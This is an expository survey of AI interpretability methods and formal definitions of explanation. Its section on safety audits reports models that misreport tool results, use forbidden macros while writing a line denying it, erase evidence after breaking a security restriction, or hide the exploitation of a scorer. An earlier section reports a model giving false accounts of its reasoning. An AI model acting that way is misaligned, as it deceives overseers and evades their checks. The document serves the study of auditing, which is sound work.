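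Steerling's concept layer sits between the main network and the final step that scores possible words. Each word's score is the sum of the concepts' contributions, plus a remainder that no concept accounts for. Suppose the word "goal" has a score of 3.0, of which football contributes 2.1, optimism 0.3 and the remainder 0.6. Removing football from the layer then lowers the score by exactly 2.1. An ordinary sparse autoencoder can't guarantee this, because it isn't part of the model's calculation.

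The exact arithmetic doesn't show that "football" is the right name for a variable. Madsen and colleagues treat a concept as a variable that the model computes with, paired with a description that people read. Leakage is a mismatch between the two. If a variable called "sports" also carries information about gender, its contribution to the score is correct but its description is incomplete. Training penalizes the model when its concept variables disagree with the annotator's labels, so the descriptions can only be as accurate as those labels. The checks on the labels were lenient, counting a concept as correct if it was "at least minimally present" in the passage.

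Concept layers appear to reduce accuracy only modestly. Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without them over a thousandfold range of computing power, and found a small loss that did not grow with scale. Larger models also predicted the concepts more accurately and relied less on the remainder. Steerling came within about 10% of the average benchmark scores of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power, but that comparison can't separate the effect of the concepts from the effect of less training.

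The guarantee covers only the last step. A user can see that "football" raised the score of "goal", but not how the layers below classified the passage as being about football. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim that the whole model is understandable. Other designs place concepts deeper in the network. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) does so at several layers, but lets the model learn its own concept dimensions instead of using a fixed list, so people have to work out afterwards what those dimensions mean.

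### Variables made of words

In all the bottleneck models described so far, the final calculation doesn't use the wording of the concepts, so Wentworth's random-string argument applies to them too. *Chat-CBM* (2025) instead gives the concepts to a language model as words, together with their scores, and the language model produces the answer. Replacing "red wing" with a random string would therefore remove information from its input. Users can also add or remove a concept in plain language while the system is running, which a fixed numerical output layer doesn't allow.

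The deep learning researcher Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed a more ambitious version in 2025. Their "Scientist AI" would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. Its hidden variables could be statements in ordinary language, such as "the patient has an infection", and a neural network would estimate the probability that each statement is true. Any sentence could serve as a variable, so the system wouldn't need a fixed list of 33,000 concepts. The 2025 paper doesn't include a trained system, so it has no measurements of how much accuracy the design would lose.

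When a network takes a sentence as input, the wording affects the calculation, so the random-string argument no longer applies directly. But the network may still connect the sentence to the wrong thing. Most training text is evidence that somebody wrote a sentence, not that the sentence is true. A network could learn to estimate how likely experts are to assert a statement, and those estimates could obey the rules of probability just as well as estimates of whether the statement is true. This would be a reasoning shortcut on a much larger scale. Labelled examples would expose it only where experts are wrong and the labellers know it.

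## Graphs and descriptions of what large language models compute

Most large language models have no concept layer, so researchers have to work out the models' intermediate steps after training. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published one method that draws these steps as a graph of labelled nodes and another that describes a model's internal state in English sentences. OpenAI has tried training networks with so few connections that people can read them directly.

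### How researchers build an attribution graph

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between tokens, and a group of units called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes the information at each token. Many MLP units are polysemantic, so *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with features. Its method has five steps.

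1. Train a cross-layer transcoder. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to reproduce the outputs of the MLPs. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to that layer's MLP output and every later one.
2. Choose one prompt, record the original model's attention patterns on it, and hold them fixed.
3. Add error nodes, which hold the difference between the original model and its replacement. With these corrections, the replacement gives exactly the original output for this prompt.
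4. Draw an arrow from each active feature to every later feature it affects, then remove the nodes and arrows that have little influence on the output. This typically removes nine nodes in ten and reduces the behaviour explained by a fifth.
5. Label the remaining features by reading passages that activate them, and group those that play the same part into "supernodes".

An arrow's weight is the activation of its source multiplied by the strength of the connection. In an invented example, a feature for Texas has an activation of 2 and a connection of strength 0.6 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", so the arrow between them has a weight of 1.2. If a feature for capitals contributes 0.9 and an error node 0.3, the total input to the "Austin" feature is 2.4, and half of it comes from the Texas feature.

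Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million features. One prompt was about the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". The graph also contains a direct arrow from Dallas to "Austin", which could mean that the model had memorised the answer. But the output also depended on the state features, since it changed to "Sacramento" when the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features from a similar prompt about Oakland.

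### The likeness to a Bayesian network

The Dallas graph looks much like Pearl's sprinkler network, with readable labels and no cycles. But a Bayesian network's tables cover every setting of a node's parents, while the weights in an attribution graph apply to only one prompt. A missing arrow in a Bayesian network represents an assumption of independence, whereas one in an attribution graph may mean that the researchers pruned it or that the influence runs through attention patterns, which the method doesn't trace. Attribution graphs also contain error nodes, which have outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, and which nobody can interpret.

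The labels have the same status in both kinds of graph, because the arithmetic would be identical if "Texas" were called X7. The swap with California is the evidence for what the node represents. Someone who replaced X7 with its counterpart from the Oakland prompt would still get "Sacramento" and could infer that X7 had represented the state. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before they measured the effects of such interventions, so they could not adjust the names to fit the results.

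Grouping features into nodes still requires judgement. On a prompt about an acronym, three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts. Ameisen and colleagues treated them as one node because only the initial D mattered for that prompt. On another prompt, the differences between the three features might matter.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

The researchers' graph for 36 + 59 has two main paths. On the first, features for the approximate size of the numbers feed into a feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which feeds into "the sum is near 92". On the second, features for the final digits feed into "ends in 6 plus ends in 9", which feeds into "the sum ends in 5". The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

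The middle features work like entries in an addition table. They are necessary because a feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total is above a threshold. Suppose a single feature had to detect sums of 5 directly from the two numbers. Its totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 would both have to be above the threshold. But those two totals add up to the same amount as the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because the same four numbers contribute in the same positions. So the total for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4 would also be above the threshold, and the feature would become active for a sum of 4 or 6.

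Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by suppressing features in the original model. When they suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. The features for a sum near 92 stayed mostly intact. By the same reasoning, suppressing the final 9 should give 92, but the model answered 91. The graph therefore correctly separates the two paths but does not predict every digit.

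Addition features are unusually easy to name, because researchers can run all 10,000 problems from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99 and see exactly when each feature is active. But Ameisen and colleagues made many mistakes when they labelled features from ordinary text alone. For example, they took the "6 plus 9" feature to mean "the sum ends in 5", because a 5 usually followed.

That feature is also active in text that contains no written sum. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps the model predict the year 1995, because the journal's volume number plus 1959 gives the year. Replacing it with a "9 plus 9" feature changed the prediction to 1998. People have no single word for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9", but that phrase still describes the feature in contexts the researchers did not have in mind when they found it.

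### The model's account of its own method

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schools: it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph for this longer conversation contained the same features as before, including a rough estimate of the sum but no carried 1. If the model had been carrying, suppressing a final digit should have disturbed its estimate of the sum's size, but it mostly did not.

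Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process. The model's account of how it got an answer is another output that needs explaining. Researchers construct an attribution graph from the model's internals. This account can also be wrong, but they can expose errors by intervening on the model.

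A model's written reasoning only sometimes describes its computation accurately. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, its graph showed it computing the square root of 64, as it had written. When a problem required the cosine of 23,423, which Claude can't compute directly, it wrote that it was using a calculator, though it had none. When the user suggested that the final answer was 4, the graph showed Claude working backwards from it. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8. Suggesting other answers changed the cosine it wrote to match, but did not change the square root.

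The researchers already had a clear guess about what they would find in these examples, which auditors usually don't have. The graphs have also not yet led to a general test for telling honest reasoning from invented reasoning.

### Where the graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are the successful ones, and they say that even these capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work.

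Fixing the attention patterns causes some of the worst failures. When asked to choose the year the Second World War ended, the model correctly picked option B, 1945. The graph linked this choice to a feature that marks B as correct, but did not show how the model had identified 1945 as the right year. When the model refused a scrambled request for malicious software, nobody could trace why, because nearly all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes. The graphs also leave out inactive features. A model may invent an answer because its "can't answer" features were suppressed, and by default the graph would not show those features.

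A transcoder can also split one concept among many features, as large sparse autoencoders do. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that the model completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Even after pruning, a graph can contain hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, and the simple diagrams in the papers are the researchers' own summaries.

The replacement may also compute the answer differently from the original. Without error nodes, the largest transcoder for a small 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on only half of a set of test prompts. With error nodes, the outputs match by construction, but the two can still respond differently to an intervention. Their responses were similar one layer after the intervention (cosine similarity of about 0.8) and diverged more in later layers.

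In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) compare the replacement to a laboratory animal that stands in for another species. They object that a test of outputs counts two mechanisms as equally faithful if their outputs always match, even when the readable parts of one correspond to nothing in the other. They accept that the Dallas experiment partly escapes this objection, because the answer "Sacramento" came from the original model. Some other checks are weaker. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure guarantees certain effects on features in the layers where they intervene, and they rely most on changes in the final output.

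Other researchers have reached similar results on two of the main examples. Nikankin and others, who studied units instead of transcoder features, had already found that language models add by combining rough rules about size and final digits. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for drawing the graphs for models with public weights. *ADAG* (2026) reports that a later study of one such model, Llama 3.1 8B, found very similar steps from Dallas to Texas to Austin. *ADAG* also automates the manual work by clustering the features and having a language model describe each cluster.

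### Networks with mostly zero weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI avoided the need for a replacement by training small language models on Python code and setting all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each unit therefore had few connections, which made the network less likely to spread a concept across many units.

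The researchers then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks. They froze every node outside the circuit at its average activation, so those nodes carried no information about the particular input. The circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary networks that predicted code about equally well.

One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and nine connections. One unit is active on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention step uses the first unit to locate the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the closing mark. Removing the circuits severely damaged performance on the tasks, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

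Another circuit determines whether a Python list contains another list and therefore needs two closing brackets. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers realised that this average would shrink as the list grew longer, and predicted that the network would then leave out a bracket. Both this network and ordinary networks of similar ability made that mistake. A correct prediction about new inputs is better evidence of understanding than a plausible set of labels, and the researchers made this one by reading nine or fewer connections at a time.

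Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple and interpreted them by hand, spending about a day on each. Outside the task, some of the nodes also responded to other things. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) takes a more general sample and reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary networks.

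Gao and colleagues call these sparse networks extremely inefficient to train and run, and think such networks are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They had not managed to keep networks readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also tried training a sparse network alongside an ordinary one, with translations between their layers, so that people could read the sparse one instead. The first results were promising, but this approach brings back the problem of explaining one network by studying another.

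### Training a model to describe activations

The remaining approach uses language models to interpret activations. An activation oracle is a copy of a language model that has been trained further to take activations as part of its input and answer questions about them. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained theirs on about a million examples. Some were questions about instructions the original model had received, some were yes-or-no questions such as whether a review was positive, and others required the oracle to predict the words before or after the point where the activations came from.

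Other researchers had trained models to hint at a secret word without ever writing it. An oracle tested on these models named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internals. Oracles matched or beat every other method on three of the four kinds of test.

With an oracle, someone has to think of the right question. A natural language autoencoder does not need one. In the version by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, a verbalizer V turns an activation h into a few short paragraphs, z. A reconstructor R then turns the paragraphs back into an activation. Training reduces the average of

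‖h − R(z)‖²

It is designed like a sparse autoencoder, except that English text replaces the list of feature strengths. For three Claude models, the reconstructions accounted for 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

### Whether a fluent description is true

This formula does not require the text to be true, or even readable. The descriptions are fluent because training begins with summaries written by another Claude model and then penalises the verbalizer for drifting too far from their style. Those summaries were guesses about what a language model would be processing at the end of a passage.

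Šekrst and Geld argue that a good reconstruction shows only that a description identifies an activation. Suppose the verbalizer writes "baking" whenever the text is about dogs, and the reconstructor turns "baking" into the activation for dogs. The reconstruction is perfect even though the description is false. The network that labeled every 0 as 1 and still got every XOR right had the same problem. The starting summaries make a complete swap unlikely, but smaller errors of the same kind could remain.

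Claims about the input text are easy to check, and many are false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a description of a passage on Korean history could name a chronicle the passage never mentions. Claims were more often right when they concerned general themes rather than details, and when they recurred over several neighbouring tokens. Removing a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but not reliably enough to test whether a single sentence was true. Because these checks cover claims about the input text, they don't show how often the descriptions are wrong about the model's reasoning, which is what auditors want to know.

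The researchers also checked whether the descriptions contained a private code between the two halves. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The researchers also tested the descriptions by editing them. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme the first line of a poem with "rabbit". The researchers took the description from the end of that line, changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and related words to match, and used the reconstructor to turn this edit into a change in the activations. The model then switched rhymes about half the time. In another experiment, the prompt showed that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model gave even numbers although the user had asked for odd ones. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in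 the description made odd answers more common. This result is more convincing because the edit did not include the answer it produced. Šekrst and Geld accept that it shows a causal connection, but point out that the activation could represent the instructions in the prompt rather than a belief about rewards.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle's description can also be correct only because the oracle reconstructed the nearby text from an activation and answered from that, as any reader of the text could. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) checks for a related fault by swapping in a different activation while keeping the list of candidate concepts fixed, to see whether the ranking changes. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), a separate model answers questions from the description without seeing the activation or the original text, so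 that the question cannot influence what the description contains.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, looked for information that a model represents but can't report. They asked the small model Qwen3-8B to judge the age of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. It was nearly always more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. Descriptions that merely copied the text would not have improved its accuracy. But the verbalizer that writes the descriptions is itself a language model, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that it could draw inferences that go beyond what the activation contains.

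Bazzani and Mossing got worse results when they asked why a model had made a mistake. They gave Qwen 30 questions with the right option marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked. If Qwen chose wrongly, they removed the mark to see whether its answer changed, and tested whether the descriptions could predict the outcome. Neither longer training nor a better design improved the predictions. They cite another 2026 study, by Karvonen and others, in which several methods that read activations were no better than the transcript alone at predicting how changing a prompt would affect a model's behaviour.

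They also found that after the first 100 rounds of training, the reconstructions kept improving, but the descriptions became less informative about a book's period and about the methods Qwen used on mathematics problems. Rewarding true claims about the text only during a short final phase reduced false ones, but doing so throughout training made the descriptions vague.

Descriptions can carry over to related models. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) reused autoencoders on lightly retrained versions of the original models, and the reconstructions became noticeably worse only for the largest model. This matters to auditors, who often study a model while its developers are still changing it.

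### What the descriptions revealed in audits

Anthropic has used these autoencoders in safety audits reported in its system cards, the documents it publishes with new models. The best-supported finding concerns an early version of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions referred to the user as a native Russian speaker long before the reply began, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues searched the training data. They found prompts that had been translated into English but were still paired with answers in the original language.

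In another case, the auditors rigged a tool to give 492 as the answer to a sum, and Opus 4.6 reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had already worked out 491 and used that instead of the tool's result, and an attribution graph supported this. The descriptions referred to deception only at the point where the model misreported the tool's result, so the researchers did not conclude that it had planned to deceive.

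The system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a task that prohibited macros, a kind of software shortcut. The model used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it had not. Descriptions of the model's computation mentioned a grader and presented the line as a way to mislead it, though the model had written nothing about a grader or about misleading one. Bazzani and Mossing report two similar findings. An early version of Mythos Preview broke through a security restriction and then removed the evidence, and the descriptions presented the removal as an attempt to avoid detection. During the training of Opus 4.8, descriptions referred to a grader that neither the prompt nor the output had mentioned.

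Auditors also want to know whether a model behaves well only because it has recognised a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each Opus 4.6 transcript and counted the transcript if any description referred to an evaluation. In 10 of 16 sets of tests, more than 5% of transcripts met this criterion, and in seven of those ten the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Two of 50 transcripts of ordinary programming sessions (4%) also met it, and both were about designing evaluations. Making the tests more realistic generally lowered the rate.

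Šekrst and Geld, who work outside the company, do not think this shows that the model believed it was being tested. An activation that represented artificial wording or a benchmark's format would show the same difference between tests and real use, and would respond to the same rewriting. They also worry that regulators who hear of a method for reading a model's thoughts will treat its descriptions as testimony, and the absence of suspicious ones as proof of innocence. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, the sampled descriptions mentioned an evaluation less often than the model's own writing did.

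Planting a secret in a model allows a stricter test, because the researchers know the right answer. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scores its answers, and to conceal this. One supposed flaw was that the system gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. With an autoencoder, an AI auditor could discover the model's underlying motive without access to its training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help the auditor do this. But the autoencoder did not help it find significantly more of the model's individual habits, and descriptions from autoencoders trained on a later layer never mentioned the scoring system. An auditor who had chosen that layer would have read fluent descriptions of the model's odd preferences without learning what connected them.

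## Definitions of a useful explanation

An auditor who learns that a model tends to put chocolate in recipes can explain its recipes, but not why it has that tendency. In everyday speech, the tendency and the reason for it would both count as explanations. Researchers have tried to define more precisely what makes one explanation better than another, first for Bayesian networks and later for neural networks. Most of their definitions compare probabilities or the effects of interventions, and don't use the nodes' names.

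*Most Relevant Explanation in Bayesian Networks* (Yuan, Lim and Lu, 2014) follows Lacave and Díez in distinguishing three kinds of explanation for a Bayesian network. An explanation of the evidence accounts for what someone has observed, as rain accounts for a wet lawn. An explanation of the model presents the graph and its tables in a form that people can examine. An explanation of the reasoning shows how the calculation led from the evidence to the conclusion. This is harder for a Bayesian network than for a program that imitates human reasoning, because the network follows the rules of probability whether or not people think that way. Most of the formal definitions concern explanations of the evidence.

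### The best explanation of a wet lawn

*A Brief Introduction to Graphical Models and Bayesian Networks* (Murphy, 1998) uses a four-node version of Pearl's sprinkler network. The sky is cloudy half the time. The probability of rain is 0.8 when it is cloudy and 0.2 otherwise. The probability that the sprinkler runs is 0.1 when it is cloudy and 0.5 otherwise. The grass gets wet with probability 0.9 if only one of them happens and 0.99 if both do, and it stays dry if neither does. Suppose someone sees that the grass is wet and asks why.

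An older definition, due to Pearl, picks the most probable assignment of values to all the unobserved nodes. The joint probability of cloud, no sprinkler, rain and wet grass is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.324. The total probability of wet grass is 0.647, so once someone has seen the wet grass, the probability of cloud, no sprinkler and rain is 0.324 / 0.647, or about 0.50. The next most probable assignment is a clear sky with the sprinkler on and no rain, at 0.28.

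Yuan and colleagues object that such answers contain too much. They allow an explanation x to mention only some of the nodes, and they score it by how much more probable it makes the evidence e than its alternatives do:

score(x) = P(e | x) / P(e | not x)

The generalised Bayes factor scores an explanation by dividing the chance of the evidence when the explanation is true by its chance when the explanation is false. The explanation with the highest score is the most relevant explanation. When it rains, the sprinkler also runs 18% of the time, so the chance of wet grass is 0.18 × 0.99 + 0.82 × 0.9 = 0.916. Without rain, the sprinkler runs 42% of the time, so the chance is 0.42 × 0.9 = 0.378. The score for rain is 0.916 / 0.378, or 2.42. The score for the sprinkler is 0.927 / 0.527, or 1.76.

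| Explanation | Chance of wet grass if it is true | Its probability before anyone sees the grass | Its probability afterwards | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.916 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 2.42 |
| Cloud and rain | 0.909 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.92 |
| Cloud, rain, no sprinkler | 0.900 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 1.78 |
| Sprinkler | 0.927 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 1.76 |
| Rain and sprinkler | 0.990 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 1.61 |

Rain alone has the highest score of all 26 possible explanations. Adding the sprinkler raises the chance of wet grass from 0.90 to 0.99, a factor of 1.1. Yuan and colleagues proved that an addition can improve the score in this case only if the factor is above 1.71.

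The score is also the factor by which the evidence multiplies the odds of the explanation. Seeing the wet grass raises the odds of rain from even to 2.42 to 1. On a scale that Yuan and colleagues take from the statistician Harold Jeffreys, a factor between 1 and 3 is "barely worth mentioning". Even the best explanation is weak here, because the grass had a 65% chance of being wet anyway. In one of their test cases, an electric circuit with four gates that may be faulty, the best explanation scored 42.6. It listed two gates as faulty and left out the other two, which the most probable full assignment had listed as working.

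If we rename the nodes X1, X2, X3 and X4, every figure in the table stays the same, and the most relevant explanation of X4 = 1 is X3 = 1. This explanation is the right length and has the best score, but a reader who doesn't know what X3 stands for learns nothing about the lawn from it.

Yuan and colleagues avoid this situation by assuming that someone has already marked the nodes that can serve as explanations, such as the diseases in a medical network. *A Taxonomy of Explainable Bayesian Networks* (2021) likewise illustrates the method with a patient who is short of breath, where the candidate explanations are conditions that doctors know. In a network with learned hidden nodes, someone would have to ground the nodes before marking them.

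### Probability, surprise and cause

How a network divides up the world also affects which explanation is best. *Defining Explanation in Probabilistic Systems* (Chajewska and Halpern 2013, originally from 1997) repeats a cautionary example from Pearl. Given a patient's symptom, perfect health has a probability of 0.8 and a fatal disease 0.2. A node is then added for the patient's next holiday, with eight equally likely destinations if the patient is healthy. Each combination of health and a destination has a probability of 0.1, so the most probable full assignment now includes the fatal disease. A person would notice that the holidays are irrelevant, but when an algorithm chooses the hidden nodes and the number of values for each, nobody may know which of its distinctions are irrelevant.

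Chajewska and Halpern compared Pearl's approach with that of the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, who held that an explanation must make a surprising fact less surprising. They measured this by explanatory power, which is the probability of the fact given the explanation, divided by the fact's probability without the explanation. In their example, a bag holds 99 coins that land heads nine times in ten and one coin that lands tails nine times in ten. Someone draws a coin, tosses it and gets tails. The probability that the coin is one of the 99 is still 0.92, so Pearl's definition selects that explanation, even though it makes tails unlikely. Gärdenfors's definition selects the odd coin, which makes tails likely but is probably not the coin that was drawn.

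Yuan and colleagues' score agrees with Gärdenfors's account in this case. The odd coin scores 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, although its probability is only 0.08. The most relevant explanation can therefore be one that is probably false. Such an explanation may be useful to an engineer who wants a list of faults to check, but it would be a poor guide for betting on which coin somebody had drawn.

Chajewska and Halpern's own solution is to report both an explanation's explanatory power and its prior probability. One explanation beats another only if it is at least as high on both. In the lawn example, neither explanation beats the other, because the sprinkler has slightly more explanatory power than rain (1.43 against 1.42) but rain had the higher prior probability (0.5 against 0.3). The user gets a short list of explanations and has to decide which number matters more.

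They also required an explanation to be a cause. A falling barometer makes a storm more probable, but it doesn't explain the storm. It can explain why somebody believes a storm is coming, which they argued should be treated as a separate question. The distinction applies to any model's output. If a network detects pneumonia from a shadow on an X-ray, the shadow explains the network's estimate but not the patient's illness.

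### What the listener already knows

Gärdenfors made explanations depend on what the listener already knows. In his example, a Mr Johansson has lung cancer. A close friend who knows that he worked with asbestos needs to hear that asbestos causes lung cancer, while a doctor who knows that asbestos causes lung cancer needs to hear that he worked with it. Halpern and Pearl (2008) formalized this idea in *Causes and Explanations*. They represent the listener's knowledge as the set of situations the listener considers possible, and they set four conditions that a fact must meet to explain an event for that listener.

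1. The event happens in every one of these situations, because the listener already accepts that it happened.
2. In every one of them in which the fact is true, the fact is enough to cause the event.
3. The fact includes nothing superfluous.
4. The listener considers the fact possible but doesn't yet know that it is true.

Few everyday explanations fully meet the second condition, so Halpern and Pearl also define partial explanations. For example, Victoria's trip to the Canary Islands doesn't explain her tan if the islands were cloudy and she got the tan at a salon. If the probability that it was sunny there is 0.9, given that she went and is tanned, the explanation has a "goodness" of 0.9.

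The listener in this definition may not know the facts, or in an extended version the causal connections either, but always understands the variables. Chajewska and Halpern had gone further by assuming that the user knows everything the system knows, though they called this assumption unrealistic. Suppose the explanation from a learned network is that Mr Johansson had a high value of X7, and that 70% of people with a high X7 develop lung cancer. The friend learns something new about a cause, and the explanation includes the causal connection. But he can't tell whether his own X7 is high or how to lower it.

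Halpern and Pearl give the example of a television that has no picture for reasons outside the model. The failure is inexplicable, but adding a variable for the unknown cause makes it explicable. They observe that medicine does the same when it names a cluster of symptoms "so as to serve as explanations". An algorithm that inserts a hidden node above a group of symptoms does this automatically. Whether the new node explains anything depends on evidence that it exists apart from those symptoms, and the kidney yang nodes lacked that evidence.

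### Why the bank refused Alice

*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) is an attempt to make causal definitions practical. Its example is an invented bank, the Old Boys' Club Bank, which checks the credit scores of men and rejects everybody else. Alice has bad credit, and the bank rejects her. The reason is her gender, since nobody looked at her credit score.

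Suppose a bank refuses Alice a loan because she is a woman, without checking her credit score, which is low. Simple tests fail to identify her gender as the cause. If she had been a man, the bank would have checked the score and still refused the loan. If her credit had been good, the bank would still have refused her because she is a woman. Changing either fact alone makes no difference, so neither seems to be a cause. SHAP, a popular method that divides responsibility for a prediction among the inputs, splits it about evenly between gender and credit.

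Halpern's theory of causes gets the right answer by holding part of the actual story fixed. Alice did not fail a credit check, because she never had one. If we hold that fact fixed and suppose she had been a man, she would have got the loan. But the theory requires searching through every set of facts one might hold fixed, and the number of sets doubles with each additional variable.

Urbaniak and colleagues replace the search with random sampling. Their method repeatedly picks some facts to hold fixed, changes a suspected cause, and records whether the outcome changes. It produces a score instead of a yes or no. They prove that, under certain conditions, the exact score is positive if and only if the suspected cause counts as a cause under Halpern's theory. A limited sample can still miss a connection that shows up with only a few sets of fixed facts. When they stopped holding facts fixed,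 the method ranked Alice's credit above her gender.

The verdict depends on the model having a variable for "failed a credit check". The method needs a causal model as input, and Urbaniak and colleagues acknowledge that many mechanisms can fit the same data. A model learned from the bank's decisions might combine gender and credit in one hidden node, leaving no separate credit-check variable to hold fixed.

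### When a simple algorithm describes a network

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that a neural network's weights and activations are, in one sense, a complete causal explanation of its outputs, but this explanation gives people no understanding. They ask instead when a simple algorithm, written in terms that people know, faithfully describes the network.

Their answer compares two routes. Suppose a researcher intervenes on the network by setting some of its activations. On one route, the researcher lets the network finish its calculation and then translates the result into the algorithm's terms. On the other, the researcher translates the intervention first, makes the corresponding change in the algorithm, and lets the algorithm finish. If the two routes end in the same place for every intervention that has a translation, the network and the algorithm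 are consistent descriptions of the same process. In symbols,

τ(network after intervention I) = algorithm after intervention ω(I)

where τ translates states and ω translates interventions. In the version closest to everyday use, each variable in the algorithm corresponds to its own group of units, and the translation ignores any units left over.

One of Geiger and colleagues' examples is a small model that outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. Two units between the inputs and the output store the inputs on axes tilted by 20 degrees.

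| Inputs | First unit | Second unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0.94 | −0.34 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1.28 | 0.60 | 1 |

The algorithm fits the model, but only through a translation that combines the two units. To test whether the first unit alone stands for the first input, a researcher can run the model on 0, 1 and replace that unit's activation with the one from 1, 0. If it does, the model should now behave as if both inputs were 1. Instead, both activations are 0.94, a combination that no pair of inputs produces, and the model outputs 0. If the researcher tilts the axes back before making the swap and tilts them again afterwards, the activations are 1.28 and 0.60, and the output is 1. The factors in the school tests were rotated in the same way, but the scores couldn't show which axes were right, as swaps can here.

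Researchers apply this test to real networks by making many such swaps and counting how often the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. The experiment that changed Austin to Sacramento was much like one of these swaps. The percentage of successful swaps measures how well the algorithm describes the network, so the description can be partly right.

### Translations that fit any network

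The definition doesn't limit how complicated the translation may be. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved under five assumptions that, without such a limit, almost any algorithm fits almost any network, at least for the kind of swaps that researchers use in practice.

- The possible inputs can be listed, as sentences can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
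- In every layer, some activations lead to each possible answer.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network gives the right answers on the task.

Roughly, the second assumption means that a layer's activations identify the input, so a sufficiently powerful translation can use them to supply whatever value the algorithm would have at that point. The third assumption means that, after a swap, the translation can always find activations that lead to the answer the algorithm requires. The translation therefore does the algorithm's computation, and the network only has to produce different activations for different inputs.

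Sutter and colleagues also showed that such translations can be learned in practice. One task was to complete sentences like "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm has a single inner variable, which records the order of the names. With a flexible, nonlinear translation, the algorithm perfectly fitted language models with random weights, even though these models could not do the task. On another task, comparing pairs of inputs, a flexible translation reached over 80% on a random network.

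The theorem guarantees only that a perfect translation exists. Sutter and colleagues describe it as an extreme form of overfitting and say the theorem doesn't show that anyone could learn the translation from limited data, or that it would work on new inputs. This caveat is less reassuring than it sounds, because the percentages in their experiments came from examples they had not used to fit the translation. But one algorithm, which had to copy a whole input into an inner variable, stayed near 50% even with the flexible translation, probably because the translation was not powerful enough.

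Linear translations, like the tilted axes, gave more informative results. For the largest language model tested, these translations came close to a perfect fit only after full training, roughly as the model learned the task. A good fit with a simple translation is therefore some evidence about the network. But other research suggests that networks store some information in nonlinear ways, which a linear translation would miss. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because researchers have no agreed way to decide how complex a translation can be.

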